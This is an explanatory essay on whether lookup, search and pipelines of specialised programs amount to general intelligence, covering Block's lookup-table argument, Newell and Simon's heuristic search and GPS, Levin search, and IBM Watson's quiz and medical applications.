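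Levesque counts Book C as addition because it works as Book B does, except that it treats each ten-digit number as a single huge digit. So a person can use an enormous table and still be adding. With either book, the person breaks the problem into parts and combines the results. Another page or so would extend either one to lists of any length, while Book A covers only the lists printed in it.

If the job were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and Levesque wouldn't say that its user could add. So whether correct answers are good evidence of a general method depends on how many different questions could have been asked.

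### What a short conversation can show

Levesque concludes that if nobody can use a table to fake adding twenty numbers, it is absurd to expect anyone to use one to fake unrestricted conversation. That seems right. But he also claims that any workable method for producing the sums would amount to addition, and this is harder to extend to conversation. We know what a compact method for adding looks like, but he admits that we can only vaguely describe the book for conversing in Chinese.

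Shieber calculates how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover it. He starts with a deliberately generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits for all the information the universe could store. Each character of English carries about one bit, because the text before it makes most continuations unlikely. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. Since

$$\log_2(10^{200}) \approx 664$$

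a table of everything a questioner might plausibly type would outgrow the universe at around 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Shieber adds that physicists now put the limit nearer 10¹²⁰ bits, which would bring the length down to about 80 words. If the generous figure were too small by a thousand orders of magnitude, 800 words would be enough.

A judge hears only one conversation at a time, of course, and a small table could contain that one by luck. Shieber deals with this by sampling. If darts thrown at random keep landing in the red part of a board, the red part is probably large. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it does so in over three quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than

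$$e^{-k/16}$$

That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A universe-sized table would do far worse than this hypothetical machine, because the share of conversations it could cover falls by a factor of about 10³⁰ for every twenty words beyond the critical length.

The calculation assumes that the judge picks conversations at random from everything people might say. If the judge sticks to subjects the programmers expected, a modest table may do very well. Shieber mentions the "cooked demo", in which the questioner knows what the program can handle and asks about nothing else. Onlookers may be impressed, but they cannot tell whether the questions were a fair sample.

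The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended the Turing test in 1985, pointed out that a quick test works only if there is no easy way to pass without the ability being tested. A driving examiner can reasonably judge from half an hour how a learner will drive for years, because hardly anyone who couldn't drive would get through the half-hour. If learners could hire a car that drove the examiner's route from memory, passing would be little evidence that they could drive.

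Shieber gives a much simpler way to pass the Turing test than a table the size of the universe. His six-line program takes part in two tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Both judges find their partner sensible because each is talking to a person. The examiners can prevent this by cutting the machine off from outside help, just as they can defeat a small table by keeping their questions secret.

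### Impossible or merely impractical?

Block knew that his machine was too large to build, but he argues that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the table could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that the physical limit on information holds however finely matter divides. If he is right, the full machine is impossible in our universe, not merely impractical.

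That doesn't refute Block, and Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle, but the two are mostly answering different questions. Block wants to know what intelligence consists of, and an impossible machine can help with that. It gives little reason, though, to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that talks sensibly, which is the case Shieber wants to judge.

Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the resources needed multiply with every further step. This definition excludes the table, but Block points out that it does so by setting a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he had been arguing for. He also asks whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion or only postpone it for long enough. Human brains may only postpone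 it, and a compressed table might do the same.

Block thinks such a table might be feasible if the test allowed only Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine also wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in long tests misread questions, get bored and ramble. A relatively small tree combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most of them. This seems the more serious worry in practice, because a machine of this kind breaks no physical law, and whether it passes depends on how hard the judge tries to catch it. (Whether language models rely on anything similar is a question for experiments.)

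Showing that a machine doesn't rely on lookup doesn't prove that it is intelligent, and Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument. Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. It could keep talking for a decade without needing more memory, yet in 1981 he considered it arguably unintelligent. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that a similar claim, about a machine simulating a person's psychology, had gone too far.

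### Whose intelligence is it?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, asks where a giant lookup table would have come from. Almost every way of filling such a table would produce gibberish, so a table of sensible answers needs an explanation. The obvious one is that somebody used a computational description of a human brain to work out its response to every possible input. The sensible remarks would then come from the process that filled the table. Yudkowsky is discussing consciousness, and he compares the table to a mobile phone, whose conscious-sounding remarks also originate in a mind elsewhere.

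Block also compares the machine to a two-way radio, but he notes a difference. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear a question before answering it, whereas the table's programmers never hear the questions, and the machine would go on replying after they had all died. The machine therefore has a capacity that the radio lacks. Still, if it makes a clever pun at the right moment, a particular programmer, whom a colleague could identify, thought of that pun for that moment.

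Block rejects the objection that all machines get their intelligence from their makers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its later solutions would be its own, much as a child's ideas are the child's even though the parents did the teaching. Levesque's books illustrate the difference between storing answers and supplying a method. To write Book A, someone must already have worked out every sum in it. Whoever writes Book B need never have seen any of the lists, and deserves credit for the method but not for adding the numbers.

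Block calls the machine unintelligent because it does nothing except match strings. The table's history explains why its replies are sensible, but his judgment doesn't depend on other people having done the thinking. In a footnote, he imagines that the table came about through a cosmic accident. He would still call the machine unintelligent, even though there would be no programmers.

### What this means for a search engine

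A search engine is more than a lookup table, because its ranking formula also handles new queries, much as Book B handles new lists. If a cyclist asks how to find a slow leak, the engine and its designers deserve some credit for choosing the right page out of billions. But the method came from a mechanic, who realised that holding the tube under water would show where the air escapes, and wrote this down.

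If nobody has posted the sum of Levesque's twenty numbers, a classic search engine can at best give the user a page that, like Book B, explains how to add.

Adding more pages would help very little. In Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition*, researchers who don't understand arithmetic hope that a machine will start to add once they have stored enough facts like "twenty-one plus three equals twenty-four". An index of a hundred billion billion sums would still lack the total for almost every possible list of twenty numbers.

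Search engines work well in everyday use because people's questions are much less varied than random lists of numbers. Thousands of cyclists get punctures, and one mechanic's page can help them all. An engine that covers only questions somebody has already answered is therefore enough for many practical purposes.

A search engine also stays up to date more easily than Block's machine, which couldn't discuss this week's news unless its programmers updated it. A crawler can pick up an election report soon after it appears, but a journalist first has to find out who won and write it.

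## If solving problems is itself a kind of search, what is the difference?

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Plato answered that people who seem to discover something are only recalling what they knew in a previous existence, which would make all discovery retrieval. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, give an answer that needs no store of finished solutions. People can know how to test a solution without having one, so they can produce candidates until one passes.

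Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, believed that intelligent systems generally solve problems by searching. If they were right, thinking is a kind of search, and a search engine might seem to do a modest version of it.

### Candidates and tests

A symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and has processes for creating and changing them. Any general-purpose computer is one, and Newell and Simon thought the human mind was another. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by generating structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually saves work but comes with no guarantee.

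Take the equation 7X + 4 = 3X + 24. We can test a number by putting it in place of X and seeing whether the two sides agree. A crude program could try 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, and would reach the solution, 5, on its tenth attempt. A better program compares the equation with the form of a solution, which has X alone on the left and a number on the right. The 3X on the right doesn't fit that form, so the program subtracts 3X from both sides and gets 4X + 4 = 24. It then subtracts 4 to get 4X = 20, and divides by 4 to get X = 5. If the 24 were a 25, the solution would be 5.25, so the crude program would go through the whole numbers forever, while the better program would need the same three steps.

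A classic search engine also scores candidates, but its candidates are finished pages, and it can't change one to better fit what the user needs. A page that gives X = 6 can still rank first.

The better algebra program searches very little because it never takes a wrong step. Newell and Simon conclude that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. The chess programs of their day sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute much of a master's skill to stored patterns, perhaps 50,000 of them, each linked to moves worth considering.

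A grandmaster also depends on retrieval, but a remembered pattern only suggests a move, which the player still has to check against the position on the board.

Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. Deep Blue proved them wrong by beating Kasparov while examining about 200 million positions a second. Its victory is compatible with their other claim, because a machine that needs so much search to match one man may be making up for knowledge that he has and it lacks.

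### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began work on a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its method, means-ends analysis, was to compare the current situation with the goal, pick out a difference, and look for an action that reduces differences of that type. If something prevented the action, GPS made removing the obstacle a new goal.

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the puzzles GPS solved. Three discs, small, medium and large, are piled on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile to peg C one disc at a time, using peg B as needed, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

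GPS begins with the largest disc, which is on A and should be on C. The other two discs are in the way, so both must go to B. The medium disc must go first, but the small disc is on top of it. The small disc would block B, so GPS moves it to C. Then it moves the medium disc to B, puts the small disc on top of it, and moves the large disc to C. The medium disc should go to C next, so GPS moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C, and finally the small disc to C. This takes seven moves, and of the more than a thousand legal seven-move sequences from the starting position, only this one solves the puzzle.

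GPS can do this only because somebody has prepared the puzzle for it. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS needs before it can start:

| What GPS needs | In the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|
| A description of the goal | All three discs on peg C |
| Terms for describing situations | The peg each disc is on |
| Actions and their conditions | Move a disc if nothing is on top of it and no smaller disc is on the new peg |
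| Differences and ways to detect them | A disc is on the wrong peg |
| A table linking differences to actions | If a disc is on the wrong peg, move that disc |

GPS also needs a ranking of which differences matter most. If someone ranked the smallest disc first, GPS would move that disc straight to C and then have to undo the move to get any further.

George Ernst and Newell wanted to find out how many kinds of problem GPS could handle. Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, covers eleven tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with jugs, parsing sentences, continuing letter series, finding simple integrals and proving a theorem in logic. This was impressive breadth for a single program, but a person had to encode each task in a form GPS could use.

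The encoding could make a task much easier or harder. In another of the eleven tasks, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If the encoder names all six people, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways to place them and the boat on the two banks. If the encoder only counts how many of each group are on the left bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2, or 32. An encoder who counts has therefore removed three quarters of the possibilities before the program begins. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* studies how the formulation of a problem affects the efficiency of solving it. Amarel thought researchers would have to understand this relationship before they could design programs that choose their own formulations.

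GPS was less powerful because it was general. Its way of describing problems had to fit both integrals and river-crossing puzzles, and the more general such a description is, the harder it is to write methods that exploit the details of any one subject. Ernst and Newell discussed such difficulties in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). A program written only for integration could do much better at that task. By 1961 James Slagle's program SAINT had solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, more than half of them from exams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but its knowledge of calculus was no help with river-crossing puzzles.

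One of the eleven tasks is to find a walk through the old city of Königsberg that crosses each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the 1730s that no such walk exists. Every time walkers pass through a part of the city, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four parts had an odd number. GPS could search for a walk and fail to find one, but it had no way to stop searching and count the bridges instead.

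### Trying every program

If generality were the only aim, a procedure that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973 would be enough. It runs every possible program and checks what each one produces, so it works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It needs no differences, no table and no knowledge of the subject.

It can't run the programs one after another, because some never stop and there is no general way to identify them beforehand. Levin's procedure therefore runs them side by side, and gives a program that is l bits long about 2^(−l) of the total time. A one-bit program gets half the time, a two-bit program a quarter, and a three-bit program an eighth. (Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence weights environments in the same way.) If a three-bit program would solve the problem in 40 steps, the whole procedure takes about 320. In general,

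$$\text{total time} \approx 2^{l} \times t$$

where t is the time that the successful program needs to produce its answer and have it checked.

The length of that program doesn't depend on how large a case of the problem it solves, so the delay is a constant factor. If we ignore constant factors, as mathematicians often do when comparing speeds, Levin's procedure is as fast as the best program for the job. But for a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the program takes a millionth of a second, Levin's procedure takes about 40 million billion years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

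Unlike a web search engine, Levin's procedure stores no answers, but it could in principle find any answer that a computer can check, including many that nobody has thought of. Few people would call either generally intelligent. Newell and Simon seem to have anticipated this difficulty, because they define general intelligent action as behaviour that suits the system's ends in any real situation "within some limits of speed and complexity".

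### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that all methods that never check the same candidate twice do equally well on average across every possible problem on a finite set of candidates. This rules out one version of a search method that is as general as Levin's and always fast.

Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right has found a coin by the first box in four arrangements, by the second in six, and by the third in seven. Opening them from right to left gives the same figures. So does choosing the second box according to what was in the first, because across all eight arrangements the contents of one box are unrelated to the contents of the others.

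Newell and Simon make a similar point informally when they write that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can be more intelligent than another at finding them, although one may be luckier.

The theorems would make general intelligence impossible, as some people think they do, only if a general intelligence had to do better than blind search on the average of all mathematically possible problems, and almost all of those are noise. With a hundred boxes there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. The problems people meet are far more regular. For example, streets stay where they are, and a method that fixed one puncture will probably fix the next.

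Even a slight regularity makes some methods better than others. If nobody ever puts a coin in the left-hand box, four arrangements remain. A person who opens the middle box and then the right-hand one finds a coin in three of them, while a person who starts with the left-hand box has found one by the second box in only two.

The theorems do imply that a good searcher has to rely on assumptions that fit its world. People built into the better algebra program the assumption that performing the same operation on both sides of an equation leaves the solution unchanged. They also built into the search engine's ranking formula the assumption that pages containing the words of a query are likely to be relevant.

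Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, call any such assumption a skill if it narrows the search and guides it in a promising direction. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire these skills. Their example is a newborn who has to learn to get to the airport. There are too many possible movements for her to find the way by trial and error. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can later use those skills to get there, even though nobody taught them to her for that purpose.

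Earlier learning might greatly shorten a search by Levin's procedure. Suppose the system has already acquired commands that shorten the 100-bit solution to 30 bits. The factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about a billion, and a search that would have taken longer than the age of the universe takes 18 minutes. By Chollet's reasoning, the system deserves much credit for this only if it found the commands itself while solving other problems, something neither GPS nor a search engine could do.

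### Who sets up the problem?

Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets several conditions. There must be a definite, mechanical test for a solution, and a way to represent every situation that might come up, every move, and everything the solver might learn. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must predict the effects accurately. All of this must take a practical amount of computing. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle easily meets these conditions.

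An architect designing a house starts without a fully specified goal or a complete set of options. They have a budget and a rough idea of the client's needs. Nobody can list in advance all the materials and shapes they might consider, and Simon's examples range from Vermont marble to camel's hides and ice. The architect also can't fully predict the building from the plans. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, presumably unintentionally.

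According to Simon, even chess is well structured only for a single move, because over a whole game each reply from the opponent can change what the player is trying to do. He doubts that the world presents anyone with well-structured problems, and thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to say that there are only ill-structured problems "that have been formalized for problem solvers".

If he is right, the person who encoded the missionaries and cannibals puzzle did much of the work of solving it, and one could suspect that the encoding was the only part that took intelligence. Simon grants that people spend much of their effort giving problems a structure, but he and Newell argued that this is not the only real difficulty. If it were, people who had worked out how to think about one puzzle would find every later puzzle of the same kind trivial, but someone who knows how crosswords work can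 still find a new one hard.

Simon also sketches how a machine might set up problems by combining a program like GPS with a retrieval system. When the architect thinks about heating, memory or a reference book supplies a target temperature, the coldest weather to expect and a choice of fuels. The task is then well structured for a while, so the problem solver can work on it. The results bring other matters to mind, such as where the pipes will run, and the retrieval system changes the problem again. Simon compares this with a 1920s British account of how the navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments took part, and the experts on guns or engines joined when the design reached them, each group with a fairly definite task.

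In this scheme, the machine itself uses what it retrieves, whereas a web search engine leaves that to the user. Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would require a new kind of mechanism. He also reported that he and John Hayes had written a program that read simple puzzle instructions in English and turned them into input for GPS. This was a step towards having the machine encode problems itself, but the instructions already stated the rules and the goal, unlike a client's request for "somewhere nice to live".

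Simon's optimism depends on the retrieval system finding the right item among everything in its memory, at the right moment and without anyone asking for it. He admitted that researchers had little experience building large memories of this kind. Later, Ohlsson, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, still considered heuristic search an incomplete theory of human problem solving.

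In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) applies Simon's distinction to the language models of early 2025. He lists seventeen things that people contribute to such a model's success, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do). The only machine contribution he lists is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in whichever direction reduces its errors. Roitblat argues that a general intelligence would have to handle the whole job, from noticing a problem to checking the solution.

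Roitblat describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that compared doctors' diagnoses with those of a language model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time improving the model's prompt, while the doctors who had access to a model wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt made the difference and that its writers supplied the intelligence. He may well be right about the prompt, but crediting its writers with the intelligence goes too far, since a good prompt is useless without a model that can act on it.

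Counting entries is also a poor way to divide the credit. The machine's single entry covers billions of numbers that no person chose, which contain whatever the model has learned about medicine or grammar. The same method would credit evolution, parents and teachers with nearly everything a child can do. People also no longer have to supply all seventeen entries, since one program can write a prompt for another. Roitblat's question about who does which part is still worth asking about any particular success.

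The mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle that both Roitblat and Newell and Simon discuss, shows how much can depend on how a problem is set up. A checkerboard has 64 squares, which 32 dominoes cover exactly. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. One could try every arrangement, though the full board alone can be covered in more than 12 million ways. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. The same argument applies to larger boards, for which a program that tries arrangements would have to start again.

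Roitblat calls this an insight problem because trying more arrangements brings the solver no closer to thinking of the colours. He quotes Craig Kaplan and Simon, who compared this to groping for a diamond in a dark room instead of looking for the light switch. A model of early 2025 could recite the argument about colours because many web pages explain it, but Roitblat thought it couldn't have solved an insight problem whose answer nobody had published. He was predicting what experiments would find, and a famous puzzle can't test that prediction.

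Newell and Simon suggest that insight may itself be a kind of search, in which the solver looks among ways of representing the problem instead of among arrangements of dominoes. This keeps their hypothesis intact but makes it less informative, because someone still has to say what the candidate representations are and how to recognise a promising one. In 1975 they described the whole subject as largely unexplored.

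### The route planner and the Rubik's Cube

The same issue came up in 2012, when Yudkowsky argued about AI safety with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent that carries out its own plans.

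A route planner does real problem-space search. In the textbook version, the program stores a map as junctions joined by roads, each with a travel time. It starts from the user's home and always extends the quickest route it has found so far. Suppose the station is 13 minutes away over the bridge (4 minutes to the bridge and 9 more to the station) and 11 minutes away through the park (6 and then 5). The program finds the route through the park without completing the one over the bridge. The route it produces between two addresses may well be one that nobody has written down.

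Like a chess program, the route planner generates its own solutions but is still narrow, because it considers only sequences of roads on its map. It won't suggest a telephone call instead of a visit, or a short cut along a frozen canal.

Yudkowsky objected that a planner for difficult real-world problems would need to do much more than run a fixed algorithm over a fixed representation. It would have to do original research, including having new ideas and writing new programs. His example was the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In 2010, a team that included Tomas Rokicki and Herbert Kociemba proved that 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. No human brain can find such short solutions by its natural way of planning, because with 18 possible turns at each step, there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 turns. But people can study the cube's structure and write a program that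 plans in a way they can't.

The team used the fact that some positions can be solved without quarter turns of four of the six faces. This let them divide all the positions into about two billion sets of about 20 billion each, and a fast program could handle a whole set at once. Symmetry reduced the number of sets they had to examine to about 56 million. Google donated the computing, which would have taken one good desktop computer about 35 years.

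Karnofsky replied that people use Google Maps easily even though it doesn't think the way they do, so there might be ways to make more advanced tools understandable too. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that a less reassuring comparison would be just as fair. The program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and it would be hard for anyone to say why it made a particular prediction.

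Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Karnofsky's distinction is about whether a system acts or only advises, while Yudkowsky's is about how much of the problem the system has to work out for itself. A system could do original research and then only print its plan, and a very simple program can act without asking anyone, as a thermostat does.

Yudkowsky's distinction separates the cube-solving program from the people who wrote it. The program finds solutions that they could never have found by hand, but it can't solve a cube with four squares along each edge because it has no way to describe the position. The programmers could study the new cube and start looking for structure.

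## Is it enough for people to string specialised programs together?

Once the programmers had found that structure, they could write a second solver for the larger cube and a routine that counts the squares along an edge and picks the right solver. The user would then have one program for both cubes. People could also add a chess program, a route planner and a search engine, and it isn't obvious why they couldn't continue until the collection covered every job anyone wanted done.

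Programmers call the parts of such a collection modules. In a pipeline, each module passes its output to the next in an order that people have set. IBM's Watson, an ambitious pipeline, beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then applied it to medicine, where it did much less well.

### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* clues can be about almost anything, and a player who buzzes in with a wrong answer loses money. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered 62 per cent and got 92 per cent of those right.

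The IBM team first tried a pipeline it already had. Four people had spent six years on it, and it was among the best at TREC, an annual evaluation of question-answering systems. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team also tried plain text search, using the titles of retrieved documents as answers. This beat a database lookup when both had to answer every clue, but the search scores did little to show which answers were right.

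Watson's final design, DeepQA, still uses search engines, but only for part of the process. One clue the team discusses is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

Watson begins by parsing the question's grammar, finding the word that stands for the answer (such as "he"), and looking for a word that gives the answer's type, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. The team found 2,500 such types in 20,000 past clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Writing a module for each type would have been slow and brought little benefit, so the team preferred methods that work for any type. Watson also splits some clues in two. To work out which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States is farthest north, for example, it first looks for the four countries and then compares their positions.

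The next stage is retrieval. Watson couldn't use the web during a game, so the team had stocked it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Several search engines go through this store, and other programs query databases. Looking up the answer directly in a database works for fewer than 2 per cent of clues.

Watson then extracts candidate answers, such as document titles and the names of people in the retrieved passages. The correct answer is among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues, and the later modules cannot recover it for the rest. A quick check reduces the candidates to about a hundred.

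Watson searches again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. For "Nixon" it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring modules assess such evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, which supports Ford as much as Nixon. Another compares the grammar and favours Nixon, because the answer must be the person who received the pardon. Others check dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date module rules out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.

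Finally, Watson merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and turns the scores into a confidence. A common way to do this, logistic regression, uses the formula

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where each x is a module's score and each w is a weight learned from past clues with known answers. Suppose the weights are 1 for shared words, 1 for matching phrases and 4 for grammar, and w₀ is −4. If Nixon scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, his confidence is 0.73. If Ford scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, his is 0.14. On a $1,000 clue, a player who is right 73 per cent of the time gains about $460 on average by answering, so Watson should buzz in. (These numbers are invented, and Watson's actual model has more layers and also uses different weights for different kinds of clue.)

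All this took two hours per clue on a single processor and three to five seconds on 2,500 processor cores. By 2010 Watson could answer 70 per cent of clues and get about 85 per cent of those right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, says the work before the match took almost four years.

Watson does more than retrieve. It can answer a clue even if no page contains the clue's wording, and it can reach the right answer from a passage that would mislead a word-matching engine. But the team chose the stages and their order, wrote or adapted the modules, and supplied the clues from which Watson learned its weights. The team included no module for listening to the other players, so when Jennings wrongly answered "the 1920s" to a clue in the televised match about the decade in which Oreo biscuits first appeared, Watson buzzed in next and gave the same answer.

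### From the quiz to the clinic

Watson's modules were of some use outside *Jeopardy!*. In 2008 the team tried Watson on questions from TREC, which are more simply worded, and it got about 35 per cent right. The team then spent a few weeks adding modules from two older systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent, while neither older system had reached 50. By 2010 even the unadapted version got 51 per cent, so improvements made for *Jeopardy!* had also helped on TREC.

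Adapting Watson from quizzes to medicine required much more work. Kohn (2012), in *Clinical Decision Support*, lists limits of the quiz version, including fixed content and the need for past questions and answers to train on. Slides put online by NIST, the American standards institute, describe three kinds of adaptation: people had to give Watson medical textbooks and journals, train it on medical questions with known answers, and write new modules for medical language. Hospital records were also a problem, because staff couldn't search them for a word such as "rash", doctors used inconsistent abbreviations, and patients' problem lists sometimes contradicted themselves.

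IBM's researchers also made Watson a module in a larger system. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) observed that the answer to a quiz clue is usually stated in some document, while the answer to a medical case often isn't. In one of their cases, a 63-year-old man has a tremor, an expressionless face and difficulty walking, and the task is to identify which part of his nervous system is affected. WatsonPaths picks out the symptoms, queries Watson for possible causes of each, and joins the answers in a graph. The tremor suggests Parkinson's disease, which suggests damage to the substantia nigra, a part of the brain. The system then combines the confidences along the different paths.

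The study compared three systems on 500 multiple-choice questions, 156 of which asked for a diagnosis. Random guessing would get about 20 per cent of the full set right.

| System | All questions | Diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Each added layer helped, which is good evidence that people can make a system more capable by joining programs. WatsonPaths still got more than half of the full set of questions wrong, and the team had excluded questions with images. It also treats every statement as true or false, and Lally and colleagues say that reasoning explicitly about events and how they relate would require a major extension.

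Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals, relied even more heavily on people. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, trained the system to recommend the treatments they chose, and it searched the literature for supporting articles. At one session, three cancer specialists and five engineers worked through bladder cancer cases and had to choose a recommendation even where there was little evidence for any. Covering seven types of cancer took nearly six years. When a conference presentation led to new treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer within a week, people had to add the new literature and cases to the system.

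Another hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson project before shelving it. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* that IBM had by then settled for a more modest vision.

This history shows how little of the work on one cancer carried over to another. A doctor who moves from lung cancer to bladder cancer has much to learn, but she can learn it without engineers' help. The history doesn't show that a pipeline can't practise medicine. Poor records and a shortage of patient data would have hindered almost any system, and IBM's advertising had set a very high standard.

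### Adding a module for every job

After Watson's victory, people on an internet forum argued about whether it was "only" a narrow system. One side pointed out that it was moving into one occupation after another. Someone suggested that connecting it to a self-driving car would produce a taxi driver who could also make small talk, look at a suspicious mole, review your investments and fix your phone. The other side replied that Watson couldn't make a plan for an unfamiliar problem or even play Parcheesi, a simple board game, unless a person wrote a module for it.

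The case that stringing programs together is enough is stronger than it may seem. About 20 people built Watson in three years, which is 60 person-years. The US government's classification lists 867 occupations, so at that rate a module for each would take about 52,000 person-years, which a company with a quarter of a million employees could supply in under three months. Most jobs are much harder than a quiz, though. At seven types of cancer every six years, Watson for Oncology would have needed over 80 years to cover the more than one hundred types. But IBM expected to reach 12 by the end of 2017, so the pace was increasing, and the large number of modules needed isn't a decisive objection if somebody is willing to pay for them.

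*Jeopardy!* itself gives the other side a better example than Parcheesi, since a programmer could write a Parcheesi module in an afternoon. In a category called "Decode the Postal Codes", the host explains that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations and that players must name the states. The clue "Vain" stands for Virginia (VA) and Indiana (IN). Players can do this after hearing one sentence of explanation, but IBM and the producers agreed to exclude all categories that needed a spoken explanation. IBM's team could easily have written a module for postal codes, but the host could invent a different game for the next show, and players would need only another sentence to learn it.

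The modules also have to work together. If people write a separate connection for each pair, the number of connections among n modules is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Some tasks need three modules in a particular order, and the number of possible sequences grows faster still.

| Modules | Pairs | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 720 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 997,002,000 |

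Most of these combinations are useless, so nobody would need to write them all, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. If a passenger in the forum's taxi says she feels faint on a long bridge, the conversation module can interpret the remark, the medical module can recommend stopping, and the driving module can stop. But the taxi also has to weigh the danger to her against the danger of stopping on the bridge, and no module will do that unless somebody foresaw that a remark about health might affect the driving.

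Engineers can avoid most of the pairwise connections by having all modules use a common format. Fifty scoring modules make 1,225 pairs, but each of Watson's modules only has to send its scores to the final ranking, so fifty connections are enough. In *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science, Peter Voss, who runs an AI company, argues that narrow systems differ so much in their methods and data that people typically can't combine them. Watson is a counterexample, at least within question answering. When the team adapted it for TREC, they used modules that classified answers in incompatible ways without having to reconcile the classifications.

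This worked because every scoring module assessed the same candidate answers, so the ranking needed only a number from each. In the taxi, a confidence of 0.8 that the passenger is ill and a confidence of 0.8 that the bridge has no hard shoulder aren't enough to decide what the taxi should do. Voss's other objection, that engineers can't simply bolt on abilities such as memory and learning from a single example, therefore seems stronger. A module that remembers the passenger's heart condition doesn't help the driving module if the driving module can't take the condition into account.

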